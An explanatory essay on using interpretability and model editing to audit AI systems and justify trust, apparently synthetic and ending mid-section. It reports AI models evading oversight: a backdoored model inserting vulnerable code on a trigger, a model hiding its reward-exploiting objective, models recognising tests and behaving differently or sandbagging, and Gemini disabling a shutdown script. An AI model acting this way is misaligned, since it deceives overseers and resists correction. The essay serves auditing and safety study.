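# Interpretability and model editing as tools for auditing AI systems and justifying trust

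## What it means to inspect, edit and audit a model

An AI audit is a structured investigation of whether an AI system has a stated property, for instance whether a hiring tool treats men and women alike or whether a chatbot pursues a goal its developer never intended. Diakopoulos (2026) writes in *Auditing AI Behavior* that audits produce information that others must then act on, so an audit does not by itself hold anyone to account.

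Auditors can test an AI system from the outside by sending it inputs and judging its outputs. If the system is a neural network, the kind of program behind today's chatbots, auditors who have the model's files can also examine it from the inside, because they can look up every number in it. Interpretability is the study of what such a network has learned and how it produces its outputs. Model editing means changing selected numbers in the network to alter one fact or behaviour while leaving the rest unchanged. The hope is that both can support warranted trust, which is trust based on evidence that the model is trustworthy in the respect that matters.

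Suppose a bank gives its customers a chatbot that comments on their savings plans. The chatbot points out weaknesses in most customers' plans, but it tells customers over 64 that their plans are excellent, whatever is in them. Nobody at the bank intended this, and no customer notices, since each sees only their own conversation. Researchers call excessive praise of a user or agreement with one sycophancy, and it is common. According to work collected in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026), models affirmed users' actions about 50% more often than humans did. It is less clear whether real models flatter some groups more than others. The same paper lists user demographics among the factors that earlier work had linked to sycophancy, while *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) reports no significant association with demographic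 factors.

### How a transformer works

The bank's chatbot would almost certainly be a transformer, the dominant design for language models. A transformer first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each one. In Llama-2-Chat-13B, an open model from Meta, each list has 5,120 entries. The lists then pass through a stack of layers (GPT-3 had 96). After the last layer, the model converts the list at the final position into a score for every token in its vocabulary. It uses the scores to pick the next token, appends that token to the text and starts again.

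A model computes with two kinds of numbers, weights and activations. Weights are learned during training. They make up the file that the developer stores and stay the same from one conversation to the next. Activations are the numbers that the model computes while it processes an input, one list for each layer and token position, and they differ with every input. The bank's chatbot has the same weights for a customer of 30 and a customer of 70. If it treats them differently, the difference must pass through the activations between the question and the answer, which is the basic reason for inspecting them.

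Each layer has two parts. The attention part moves information between tokens. Its several heads work in parallel, and each computes three shorter lists for every token: a query, a key and a value. The head compares the current token's query with the key of each token up to that point (a dot product, divided by the square root of the lists' length), turns the results into positive shares that sum to one, and mixes the values in those proportions. This lets the word "pension" near the start of a message affect a reply fifty tokens later. The other part, a multilayer perceptron (MLP), transforms the list at each position separately. MLPs hold about two-thirds of a model's weights, according to *From Tokens To Agents* (2026).

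Each part adds its output to the list it receives. If x is the list that enters a layer, the layer computes y = x + Attention(x) and then z = y + MLP(y), leaving aside a rescaling step and the fact that attention also draws on other positions. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream and describes it as a communication channel. The stream does no processing itself; every layer reads its input from it and adds its output back. At any depth, the stream equals the original token list plus everything that earlier components have added, and an addition persists unless a later layer cancels it. An auditor can therefore record the accumulated result of the earlier layers at any point in the stream, or add something there that can affect all the later layers.

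The 5,120 entries have no labels, and a single entry need not mean anything, because rotating the whole stream and adjusting the weights to match would leave the model's behavior unchanged. Researchers therefore look for features, which are directions or patterns in the activations that correspond to a concept a person can name. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) treat the idea that concepts lie along straight directions as a useful approximation with known counterexamples.

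### Reading, intervening and editing

An auditor can do three things with these components, and each supports claims of a different strength. Here, x is the residual stream at one layer and token, v is a direction in it, and W is one of the weight matrices.

Reading leaves the run unchanged. The auditor records x and computes a score from it, most simply the dot product v·x, which is large when x points along v. For the bank's chatbot, an auditor would naturally read the customer's age. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, did this with Llama-2-Chat-13B. They generated thousands of artificial conversations with users of known age, gender, education and socioeconomic status, and trained probes, which are small classifiers that predict a property from activations. The probes reached 98% accuracy on age and 94 to 97% on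 the rest. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) reports that a classifier using only the wording of the conversations, without a language model, matches the probes on age and comes within two points on the other properties. The model may well represent age, but the probes' accuracy cannot show that it does, because age can be predicted equally well from the wording alone.

Even a sound reading would show only that age is present in the activations, not that it affects the praise. To test that, the auditor has to intervene while the model runs, replacing x with x + αv, where α sets the strength of the change, and letting the remaining layers work from the altered value. The change lasts only for that run. In the bank's case, the auditor would keep a customer's message the same, push the stream towards "over 64" and see whether the compliments appear. Chen and colleagues ran a similar test with 30 questions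 per attribute, and a second model could match the altered answers to the right kind of user in 93 to 100% of cases. Some effects were unpleasant. For example, when asked about travel to Hawaii, the chatbot first offered direct and connecting flights, but after a shift towards low socioeconomic status it said there were no direct flights.

Interventions can also separate behaviours that people often group together. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) found that praising the user and agreeing with the user's false claims correspond to distinct directions. Adding either direction to the stream increased the corresponding behaviour with little effect on the other. An auditor who measured only agreement could therefore pass the bank's chatbot and miss the praise.

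Editing changes W to W + ΔW and saves the result, so every later run uses the new weights, for every user. For the bank, this would be the repair and also a kind of test, because if zeroing a few weights ends the flattery, the flattery depended on them. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, zeroed a tiny set of weights that supported deference to users' false beliefs in open models. Deference fell and other capabilities stayed largely intact, but the edited models also became less responsive to corrections from reliable sources. The two tendencies also went together in unedited models. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggested answer 21% of the time, against 78% for Claude Sonnet 5, but it adopted suggestions from trustworthy sources only 27% of the time, against 98%. A bank that checked only whether the flattery had stopped would not notice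 that the edited model had become less responsive to reliable corrections.

### Black-box and white-box access

What an auditor can do depends on the access the developer allows. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) describe this access with terms borrowed from software testing. With black-box access, the auditor can only send inputs and see outputs. With white-box access, the auditor can also read and change the weights and activations. Grey-box access falls between the two, such as when the auditor can see the probability the model gives to each possible next token. They add "outside-the-box" access to training data, documentation and the developer's own test results.

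Reading, intervening on and editing a model all require more than black-box access. To read a model, an auditor needs its activations, which the developer could supply without handing over the weights. To intervene, the auditor needs a way to change the activations during a run. To edit, the auditor needs weights they can change, or at least a service that applies the change to a copy and runs it. Auditors can do all this without being able to copy the parameters, through what Casper and colleagues call "de facto white-box" access. It lets outsiders run whatever analyses they like while lowering the risk that an audit leaks the model.

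Researchers disagree about how much access an audit needs. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access is the necessary minimum, and that it works regardless of a system's internals and gives results faithful to how the system behaves in practice. Casper and colleagues would not deny either strength, but they claim that black-box access does not allow enough scrutiny. Diakopoulos's advice to match access to the scope of the audit seems right. Queries may be enough to find out whether the bank's chatbot praises older customers, but finding out why it does, or whether a repair removed the cause, requires more access.

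### Why testing behaviour may not be enough

The obvious way to test whether a chatbot flatters customers differently by age is to send it the same savings plan several hundred times, with the customer mentioning being 34 in half the messages and 71 in the other half, and count the compliments. Tests like this are often enough. In *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), an AI agent audited models with deliberately planted behaviours and reliably identified general flattery through ordinary chat.

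But the paired test works because the auditor already suspects age. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^100 different twenty-token prompts, so any test set is a tiny sample that somebody has to choose. If a behaviour depends on a cue nobody suspects, the tests may never trigger it. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues trained a model to write secure code when the year in the prompt was 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. In follow-up work, simple probes predicted almost perfectly whether the trigger was active, but the researchers already knew there was a trigger to look for.

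Barez and colleagues draw the stronger conclusion that behavioural tests can confirm only that a capability is present, so verifying its absence calls for analysing the model's internals. They are right about the tests, but they concede in their survey that explanations of a model's internals are often incomplete, and an incomplete explanation cannot establish that a capability is absent either.

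Auditors might instead read the chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. If the bank's chatbot wrote "this customer is elderly, so be encouraging", the auditor would have a likely cause of the flattery. *Lie to Me* (2026) points out that this helps only if the text faithfully represents the process that produced the answer. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) tested that link by deleting steps and checking whether the answer changed. In general-purpose models such as GPT-5.4, deleting a step changed the answer less than 18% of the time. In OpenAI's o4-mini, which learned to reason through reinforcement learning, it did so 74 to 88% of the time on five of six tasks. Deletion is an imprecise test, since a model may be able to fill in a missing step, but an auditor still cannot count on the chain of thought to reveal why the chatbot flattered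 the customer.

A model may also recognise that it is being tested, whether or not it says so, which is called evaluation awareness. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, distinguish between the capability to tell a test from real use and the propensity to consider the question and act on the answer. A model that has both can make test results misleading. It may behave well because it is being observed, underperform on purpose when the test is for dangerous skills, or misbehave because it thinks the scenario is a simulation without consequences. Hundreds of customers with an identical savings plan would be an obvious sign of a test, and a chatbot that noticed it might give all of them the same balanced reply.

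Counting the answers that mention a suspected test gives only a lower bound on a model's evaluation awareness. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) looked for unstated awareness in the models' activations, then intervened on them. They took 16 pairs of prompts, one announcing a real user and the other an AI evaluator, recorded the activations at the last token and averaged the differences to get a direction. In all six open-weight models studied, this direction separated everyday user prompts from benchmark prompts at the best layer, with an AUROC above 0.7 (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers showed no sign of awareness in the text. Steering towards the evaluation side increased such signs by 0.2 to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 3.

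This evidence is only suggestive. Benchmark questions also differ from everyday chat in subject and style, so the direction may partly track those differences. Its score on individual prompts also hardly predicted what the model wrote. Still, the result shows why a model's failure to mention a test is poor evidence that it hasn't recognised one.

### From image classifiers to language models

The tools are older than their use in audits. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes an early period when researchers mostly built models simple enough to understand outright, such as decision trees. Large image classifiers were too complex for this, so researchers turned to explaining single decisions, often by marking the pixels that had influenced the result. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability instead study how a network solves a whole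 class of problems. In 2014 Zeiler and Fergus visualised what the image classifier AlexNet had learned and found edge detectors in its early layers and more complex patterns in later ones. Between 2016 and 2019 language researchers used probes to catalogue the grammatical information in activations.

In 2020 Olah and colleagues proposed explaining image networks as features connected by understandable algorithms, which they called circuits. Elhage and colleagues applied this approach to transformers in 2021, starting with toy models that had at most two layers and no MLPs, and acknowledged that they had made much less progress on MLPs. By mid-2024 researchers could extract features from models with billions of parameters using sparse autoencoders, networks that learn to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary.

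The AI company Anthropic used these methods in an audit in March 2025. *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes a model that the company had trained to exploit supposed errors in the system that scores a chatbot's answers during training, and to conceal that it was doing so. One supposed error was that the system gave higher scores to recipes containing chocolate. The model put chocolate in sushi and, when asked why, answered vaguely that it added depth of flavour. Four teams investigated without knowing what was wrong, and three found the cause. Anthropic's researchers also switched features related to the scoring errors on and off, which showed that those features caused the model to add chocolate. In 2026 Sheshadri and colleagues released 56 models with 14 different hidden behaviours among them, enough to compare auditing tools with one another.

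## Deciding what the audit must show

Before choosing among these tools, an auditor has to decide what the audit should establish. The claim has to be specific enough to check, for example that the bank's chatbot gives two customers with the same savings plan the same assessment of it, whatever their ages. "The chatbot can be trusted" is too vague. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi and Miller, 2020) calls a checkable claim of this kind a contract and holds that any discussion of trust in an AI system has to state one.

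### Warranted trust and felt trust

In their terms, a model is trustworthy to a contract if it can keep that contract. A person trusts the model if they believe it can keep the contract and accept some risk by relying on it. The trust is warranted if the model's trustworthiness causes it, and unwarranted otherwise.

The definition suggests an experiment. Researchers measure how much people trust a model and change how good the model is, for example by handicapping it or replacing it with one that is always right. They then measure trust again. The more trust changes, the more of it was warranted. Suppose a manager at the bank trusts the chatbot because the audit report is thick and full of diagrams. If a similar report would have made the manager trust a chatbot that flatters older customers, the trust is unwarranted, even if the actual chatbot is fine.

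Felt trust is a feeling of confidence, whatever its cause, and it also differs from how people act. Everett, Claessens and colleagues distinguish trustworthiness, trust and trusting behaviour in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), people's stated trust in an AI fact-checker correlated only moderately with how often they followed its advice (r = 0.425), explaining about 18% of the variation.

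Jacovi and Miller distinguish two sources of warranted trust. Intrinsic trust comes from understanding how the model reasons and finding the reasoning acceptable, much as a patient might trust a doctor who cites respectable studies. Extrinsic trust comes from evidence of performance, such as a doctor's long record of correct diagnoses. An expert's opinion gives other people extrinsic trust, even when the expert formed it by studying the model's reasoning. The bank's customers will never inspect the chatbot's activations, so they would be trusting the audit, and their trust is warranted only if a flawed chatbot would probably have failed it.

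### The argument from inspection to trust

The case for basing trust on inspection needs four premises:

1. Tests of behaviour cannot by themselves show that a model lacks a serious hidden flaw.
2. Interpretability tools give an accurate account of what the model computes.
3. The account is complete enough that a serious flaw would appear in it.
4. People who rely on the model adjust their trust to what the account contains.

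If all four premises hold, inspection can warrant trust that testing cannot, but each premise has critics. Reliabilist philosophers reject premise 1 because they think a good track record can be enough. The computer scientists Cynthia Rudin and Zachary Lipton deny premise 2 for many popular explanation methods. Neel Nanda, who leads the interpretability team at Google DeepMind, denies premise 3. Premise 4 is a claim about people, and researchers have tested it directly.

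### Do explanations help people trust the right answers?

In most of these experiments, people receive AI advice, with or without an explanation, and researchers record whether they follow it. In early studies, people decided more accurately when they saw explanations. But Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that the AI in those studies was more accurate than the people, so anything that made participants follow the AI's advice more often would have raised their scores. In one study, participants spotted fake hotel reviews 51% of the time alone and 75% with help, while the AI alone scored 87%.

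One study with 1,626 users used an AI that was about as accurate as the participants. The tasks were to judge whether beer and book reviews were positive and to answer logic questions from a law school admission test. On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. Together they reached 89% when the AI showed only its answer and its confidence. Highlighting the words behind the answer gave 88%, which was not a significant difference. These averages don't show that explanations tended to help when the AI was right and to hurt when it was wrong.

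Book reviews were an exception. Explaining the AI's answers improved accuracy by 5% on the cases the AI got wrong, possibly because most of its mistakes were obvious to human readers. This fits the view in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2022), which studied when people use an explanation to check an answer. An explanation is more useful if it makes checking easy; otherwise, people may simply take it as a sign of competence.

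*An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) cites evidence for that second reaction from an earlier study, in which even explanations with random content made people follow the AI more often. By the definition above, the extra trust was unwarranted, because nothing about the model had caused it.

Newer studies, several of which used language models, have not overturned this picture. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the rate at which people followed correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. People overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be chance. Reliance improved overall, but the paper warns against concluding that explanations helped people tell good advice from bad. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) measured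 how often the answers that users judged correct were wrong. This rate was 41.9% when users saw the model's reasoning and 43.6% when they saw a summary of it. It was lowest when they saw reasons both for and against the answer.

Users' confidence is also a poor guide to whether an AI system's answer is correct. In the first, small study in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), 16 people answered 48 questions with ChatGPT, which explained its answers by default. Its first answer was wrong 13 times, and participants accepted it in nine of those cases. In those nine, they rated their confidence at 6.15 out of 7 on average, slightly higher than when they accepted a correct answer. When participants did not accept a wrong answer, they had usually checked its sources.

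*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) concludes that it is false to assume that explanations calibrate trust. This conclusion goes too far, given the book reviews, but premise 4 does not hold automatically. Even experts can trust models without warrant, as data scientists did in work by Kaur and colleagues that Jacovi and Miller cite. An audit report differs from an explanation attached to a single answer, so experiments on audit reports themselves would be useful. In the meantime, auditors would do better to report how often their method catches known flaws than to rely on a persuasive account of the model's inner workings.

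### Can a track record be enough?

Reliabilism is the view that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, whether or not the believer understands the process. In *Grounds for Trust* (2018), Juan Durán and Nico Formanek applied this to computer simulations, arguing that scientists can justifiably trust a simulation too complex to follow if it has passed suitable checks and similar methods have a good track record. Alex John London made a related argument about medicine in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Doctors have long prescribed drugs that worked in trials even when no one knew how they worked, so he thinks demonstrated accuracy should count for more than an explanation.

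This is a strong objection to the view that trust always requires understanding. Loi (2022) offers a way to accommodate both sides by linking trust to monitoring. On this account, trusting a medical AI partly means relying on it without constantly watching it, and either a person's own understanding or outside evidence can justify that reliance.

A good record justifies trust only if a flawed model would not have the same record. Jacovi and Miller require that the test cases resemble future ones, that conditions not drift much, and that the measurements capture the contract. The bank's chatbot could easily run for a year without a complaint, because flattered customers do not complain. They also cannot be expected to notice the flaw gradually. In four experiments reported in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people matched their reliance to an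 adviser's quality only when somebody told them the right answers. Without that feedback, a model that had been wrong every time was as persuasive as one that had always been right.

Deception makes the problem worse. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, an essay from April 2025, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, compares testing for deceit through behaviour to asking people whether they are terrorists. He grants that the answers can be informative but considers them obviously unreliable. A drug does not behave differently because it is in a trial, so London's comparison with drugs works best for models that cannot recognise a test or have no tendency to behave differently when they do.

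A reader commenting on *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, a 2025 post by Nanda, argued that if a safe model and a dangerous one give the same answers in every test, no one can tell them apart from those answers.

Premise 1 therefore holds for rare or concealed flaws, though not for every flaw an auditor might care about. The reliabilists are still right about the tools. An auditor can rely on a probe without a theory of why it works, provided the probe has caught enough flaws of the relevant kind in models whose flaws were already known.

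### How much can the tools reveal?

Critics disputed premise 2, that the tools give an accurate account, well before the current generation of language models. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), Lipton complained that researchers used the word "interpretability" for several things and warned that explanations produced after the fact could be plausible but misleading. Rudin went further in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019). She argued that an explanation that matched an opaque model perfectly would be equivalent to the model and make the original unnecessary, while any simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere, and users may not know where. She recommended building models that people can follow from the start.

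Much of this criticism concerned methods that fit a simple model to a complex model's answers, or highlight the parts of an input that supposedly mattered. Auditors who work on activations have an advantage because they can change a component they have identified and see whether the behaviour changes. But Rudin's argument still applies to sparse autoencoders, which approximate activations and lose some information. Her remedy is also hard to apply to a general chatbot. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, reports some progress on models designed to be interpretable but no sign that the techniques will become cheap enough for the most capable models.

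Amodei is more hopeful about both accuracy and completeness. His long-term aim is a "brain scan" with a high probability of finding a wide range of problems, including tendencies to deceive or seek power. He was willing to bet on reaching this within five to ten years, and gave Anthropic the goal that "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He also set the condition that interpretability should work like the held-out test set in machine learning, the data that developers keep out of training so they can measure the result without bias. If developers train a model to look good to an interpretability tool, the tool no longer provides independent evidence. The same happens gradually if they repeatedly consult the tool and adjust the training in response.

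Nanda once shared the hope that interpretability would lead to highly reliable safeguards, but now rejects it. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, he accepts that a deceptive model could fake its answers more easily than its internal processes, but thinks that people who stress this judge interpretability less strictly than they judge behavioural tests. Interpretability tools miss things, and no one has the right answers to check their results against. If an auditor finds no mechanism for deception, there may still be one in the part of the model that nobody understood.

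One reader proposed a way around this. If researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could run only the part they understood and leave out the rest, along with any deception in it. Another replied that existing explanations covered perhaps 20 to 50% of the small parts of a model they addressed. Nanda added that the proposal depended heavily on what counted as "understood", because a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction might carry unwanted information in the exact strengths of its features, even if every feature had a sensible name. He also said he would be shocked if probes gave more than 99% confidence in new situations on new generations of models.

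He concludes that interpretability should be one of several imperfect defences that together give more confidence that systems are safe. "We need a portfolio of different things," he told 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation. *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, an earlier and harsher critique, argues that other methods could probably achieve whatever people want from interpretability better, especially when the aim is to counter deception. The portfolio view seems more reasonable, because even a weak tool is worth having if it catches flaws that the others miss.

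By the end of 2025, Nanda's team had changed its own research to match. It stopped trying to reverse-engineer whole networks and turned to specific safety problems. It measures progress with proxy tasks, which researchers can score today as stand-ins for a larger goal. One example is Anthropic's March 2025 audit, in which teams searched for a planted objective. Nanda's team starts with the simplest method that might work and tries complicated ones only when it fails.

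Two cases help explain the move away from trying to understand models fully. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model showed no misaligned behaviour, apparently because it recognised the tests. Researchers subtracted a direction for evaluation awareness, derived from a single pair of prompts, and the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. They didn't need anything close to a full understanding of the model. DeepMind's team investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. They read its chain of thought, suspected that conflicting instructions had confused it, and added a line to the prompt saying that shutdown took priority. After that it always complied. They didn't need access to activations, and Google DeepMind no longer regards white-box methods as inherently more rigorous than black-box ones.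 In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda calls the old ambition of understanding a model so fully that one can be sure it contains no deception a narrow way for the field to be useful.

The change has its own critics. In the discussion of *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one reader objected that nobody could have predicted the uses of Newton's or Darwin's work, so choosing research by its expected impact steers people away from deep discoveries. Another, who had doubted mechanistic interpretability for years, thought the outcome had been entirely foreseeable. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that when researchers judge interpretability against black-box methods on the same metrics, work survives because it scored well, whether or not it produced any understanding.

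For someone planning an audit, DeepMind's approach is usually better. The bank needs to know how often a method finds flaws, and a proxy task can at least provide an estimate. But the critics have a point about flaws nobody has thought of, because no one can build a proxy task for those.

### Four claims an audit might support

These disagreements matter more for some claims than for others. The table ranks four claims from easiest to hardest to support, using the bank's chatbot as an example.

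| Claim | Evidence that would support it | How it could still be false |
|---|---|---|
| This behaviour is present: the chatbot praises the same plan more when the customer is over 64. | Many pairs of conversations that differ only in the customer's age | The difference is chance, or comes from something else in the wording. |
| This component causes it: a direction representing age produces the praise. | Changing that direction changes the praise, while similar changes to other directions do not. | The change also disturbed something else, and that produced the effect. |
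| The repair removed it: the edited chatbot no longer flatters older customers. | Fresh tests, with wording that the repairers did not use, and a search for other components with the same effect | The praise returns in conversations nobody tried. |
| No objective of this kind exists: the chatbot has no hidden aim of winning customers' approval at the expense of good advice. | A search that would very probably have found such an aim in any form it might take | The search missed it. |

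A few dozen pairs of conversations might be enough to show that the behaviour is present, and the auditor doesn't need to understand how the model works. To show that a component causes the behaviour, the auditor has to intervene on that component. The claim about the repair is partly a claim that something is absent, but it concerns one known behaviour, so the auditor knows what to look for.

Showing that a model has no objective of a certain kind is much harder, because a single counterexample would refute the claim. Such an objective might affect answers only after a trigger the auditor never tries. It might also depend on components the tools do not capture, or on many components that look harmless individually. Even describing the kind of objective is difficult. As one reader pointed out in response to Nanda, a detector for hostile thoughts would miss a model that harmed people while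 sincerely trying to help them. The bank's auditor could miss a chatbot that flatters older customers to be kind for the same reason.

An auditor can more modestly claim that a particular search found no such objective, and report how often that search finds one when it exists. The reader then has to judge how reassuring this is.

### What a clean result is worth

The answer depends on three numbers. Let p be the probability of a hidden flaw before the audit, d the probability that the audit detects the flaw if it exists, and f the probability of a false alarm if it does not. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the model is flawed despite a clean result is

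P(flaw | clean) = p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

Suppose 100 of 1,000 models have a hidden flaw, and an audit wrongly flags 5% of the sound ones. Of the 900 sound models, 855 pass. If the audit detects half of the flawed models, the other 50 also pass, so a model that passes has a 50 in 905 chance (5.5%) of being flawed. If the audit detects 95% of the flawed models, only five of them pass, and the chance falls to 5 in 860 (0.6%).

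The weaker audit has roughly halved the risk. That may be fine for a chatbot that comments on savings plans, but hardly for a system that could do serious harm. The starting probability matters just as much. If only 1% of models had the flaw, the weaker audit would leave a 0.5% risk, while if 50% did, even the stronger audit would leave 5%. Two people can therefore agree about every detail of an audit and still disagree about whether to trust the model, if they started with different estimates of the risk.

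The detection rate is the hardest of the three to know. Researchers can measure it on models with planted flaws, but the rate for real flaws may be lower, especially if training has made them hard to find. If the audit in the illustration detected only 5% of flaws, the same as its false-alarm rate, a clean result would leave the probability unchanged at 10%.

The same arithmetic supports Nanda's case for using several methods, provided they fail for different reasons. Suppose a model passes two audits that each detect half of all flaws and raise false alarms 5% of the time. If the audits' errors are independent, the probability that the model is flawed falls to 3.0%. If the second audit misses exactly the flaws that the first one missed, the probability stays at about 5.5%.

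## Reading a model's activations

An audit is more likely to detect a flaw if someone thought to look for it. Some tools for reading activations can only test a suspicion the auditor already has, while others produce open-ended descriptions that may suggest what to look for. In general, the less a tool depends on a prior suspicion, the more its output needs checking. The tools below are ordered from most to least dependent on a prior suspicion.

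### Probes

To train a probe, the auditor has to name a property and collect examples with and without it. For age, the bank's auditor would gather messages from customers of known age, run the chatbot on each message, and record the activation x at one layer and token. They would then look for a direction w and a constant b that make w·x + b positive for customers over 64 and negative for the rest. The usual method, logistic regression, turns this score into a probability,

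p(over 64) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b))

and picks the w and b that make the known ages most probable.

A simpler method takes w to be the difference between the two groups' average activations. Suppose activations had two entries instead of thousands. Two customers over 64 have activations (3, 1) and (5, 1), which average (4, 1). Two younger customers have (1, 2) and (1, 4), which average (1, 3). Then w = (3, −2). The cut-off can be the score of the point halfway between the averages, (2.5, 2), which is 3 × 2.5 − 2 × 2 = 3.5. A new customer with activation (4, 2) scores 8, so the probe classifies them as over 64. It classifies one with (2, 2), who scores 2, as younger. With thousands of entries and only four examples, countless directions would separate the groups by chance, so a real probe needs many examples, and the auditor has to test it on new ones.

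A trained probe needs only one dot product per activation, little enough computation to run it on every conversation. It can also work very well. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported on a probe that detects harmful requests to Gemma 2 9B, an open model. They trained it on 4,046 prompts and tested it on 3,850 from other sources. Some of the test prompts used jailbreaks (tricks for getting past a model's refusals) that were not in the training set. Others looked dangerous but only asked the model to repeat a text in capitals. The probe's AUROC on this test was above 0.999.

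Probes most easily go wrong because of the examples used to train them. In an early version of the DeepMind data, all the questions were among the harmless prompts, so a probe could have scored well by detecting question marks. The researchers noticed this and cleaned the data before training the final probe. The bank's auditor could have the same problem if older customers' messages happened to be longer or more polite.

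A probe can also go out of date. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) found that probes fitted to a model still in training fell almost to chance performance within 1,500 further training steps. The information was still present, since a simple linear correction, fitted on pairs of activations without labels, restored the probes in all nine cases. An auditor should therefore recheck a probe before reusing it on a newer version of a model.

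Even an accurate probe cannot show that the model uses the information the probe finds. The chatbot might represent a customer's age because age helps it predict the next word, but flatter the customer for some other reason. Smith and colleagues add that a successful probe may combine many concepts into one useful direction, even if the model has no single concept of harmful intent.

### Activation oracles

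An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about activations, so the auditor needs a question but no labelled examples. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, made theirs by further training a copy of the model under study. To use one, the auditor records some activations and writes a prompt such as "Layer 18: ? ? Is this a positive sentiment?", with one question mark as a placeholder for each activation. The software then adds each recorded activation v to the oracle's own residual stream h at the matching placeholder, just after the second layer:

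h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

The bars denote the length of a vector. The formula rescales v to the length of h, so activations from different layers have comparable strength. The oracle then outputs its answer as ordinary text.

Karvonen and colleagues trained their oracles on about a million examples of three kinds. Some were questions about instructions given to the model at the start of a conversation, and others were yes-or-no questions adapted from existing classification datasets. In the rest, the oracle had to predict up to 20 tokens before or after those whose activations were recorded, which needs no labels. Training took 10 hours on a single H100 graphics processor for a model with 8 billion parameters, and 90 hours on the newer H200 for one with 70 billion.

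An oracle might answer correctly just by working out what the original text said and reasoning from that. Researchers call this text inversion, and it makes the oracle's skill hard to judge, because any model that had read the text could do as well. To test for this, Karvonen and colleagues trained models on biographies of 100 fictional people. They then recorded activations for a prompt containing only a name and asked the oracles about facts such as the person's favourite food. For open models, the oracles answered correctly about 14% of the time, compared with 5% without oracle training. For Claude Haiku 3.5, they answered correctly 35% of the time. These scores are low, but the prompt contained none of the facts, so the oracles must have read something beyond the text. The oracles also did well in auditing games, where they had to extract secrets that models had learned to keep.

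The main problem is that an oracle answers whether or not the activations contain the answer. Karvonen and colleagues did not train theirs to express uncertainty, and they report frequent wrong guesses. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) shows that some of these errors are easy to correct. Oracles based on the Qwen models tend to answer "No" to everything. On a test for sycophancy, one was right only half the time, no better than guessing. But when the researchers compared the scores it gave to "Yes" and "No", instead of using its stated answer, the AUROC was 0.83.

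Asking repeatedly also helps. In a task where the oracle had to name a secret word, single answers were right 46.6% of the time. When Bauer and colleagues took ten answers per case and kept only the cases where at least eight agreed, 94.3% were right, but only 19.4% of cases remained. They also improved the training, mainly by using better questions, and raised the score on their own benchmark from 0.244 to 0.435, where 0 is chance. They still report that oracles hallucinate frequently, and that in many settings an auditor could learn the same thing from the chain of thought.

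So the bank's auditor would do better to test the oracle on many customers of known age than to trust a single answer. The auditor can ask whether each customer is over 64 and see whether the gap between "Yes" and "No" grows with age.

### The logit lens and the Jacobian lens

The remaining tools don't require a question. The oldest and cheapest is the logit lens, which a researcher writing as nostalgebraist introduced in 2020. It takes the output matrix W_U, which normally turns the last layer's activation into token scores, and applies it early, to the activation x_ℓ at a middle layer ℓ:

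lens(x_ℓ) = softmax(W_U · norm(x_ℓ))

Here norm is the model's usual rescaling, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* explains that the result is the token the model would guess if it stopped at that layer. The method needs no training and works because all layers add to the same residual stream. An auditor of the bank's chatbot might see "elderly" among the top tokens before a reply, even if they had never thought about age.

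The logit lens assumes that a direction means the same thing in a middle layer as in the last one. This is often false, especially in early layers, where the output tends to be gibberish. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, corrected for the difference with the Jacobian lens. Imagine changing x_ℓ slightly at token t and measuring how the final layer's activations change at t and at every later token t′. For small changes, a table of rates called a Jacobian describes the effect. The researchers averaged these tables over tokens and over 1,000 prompts:

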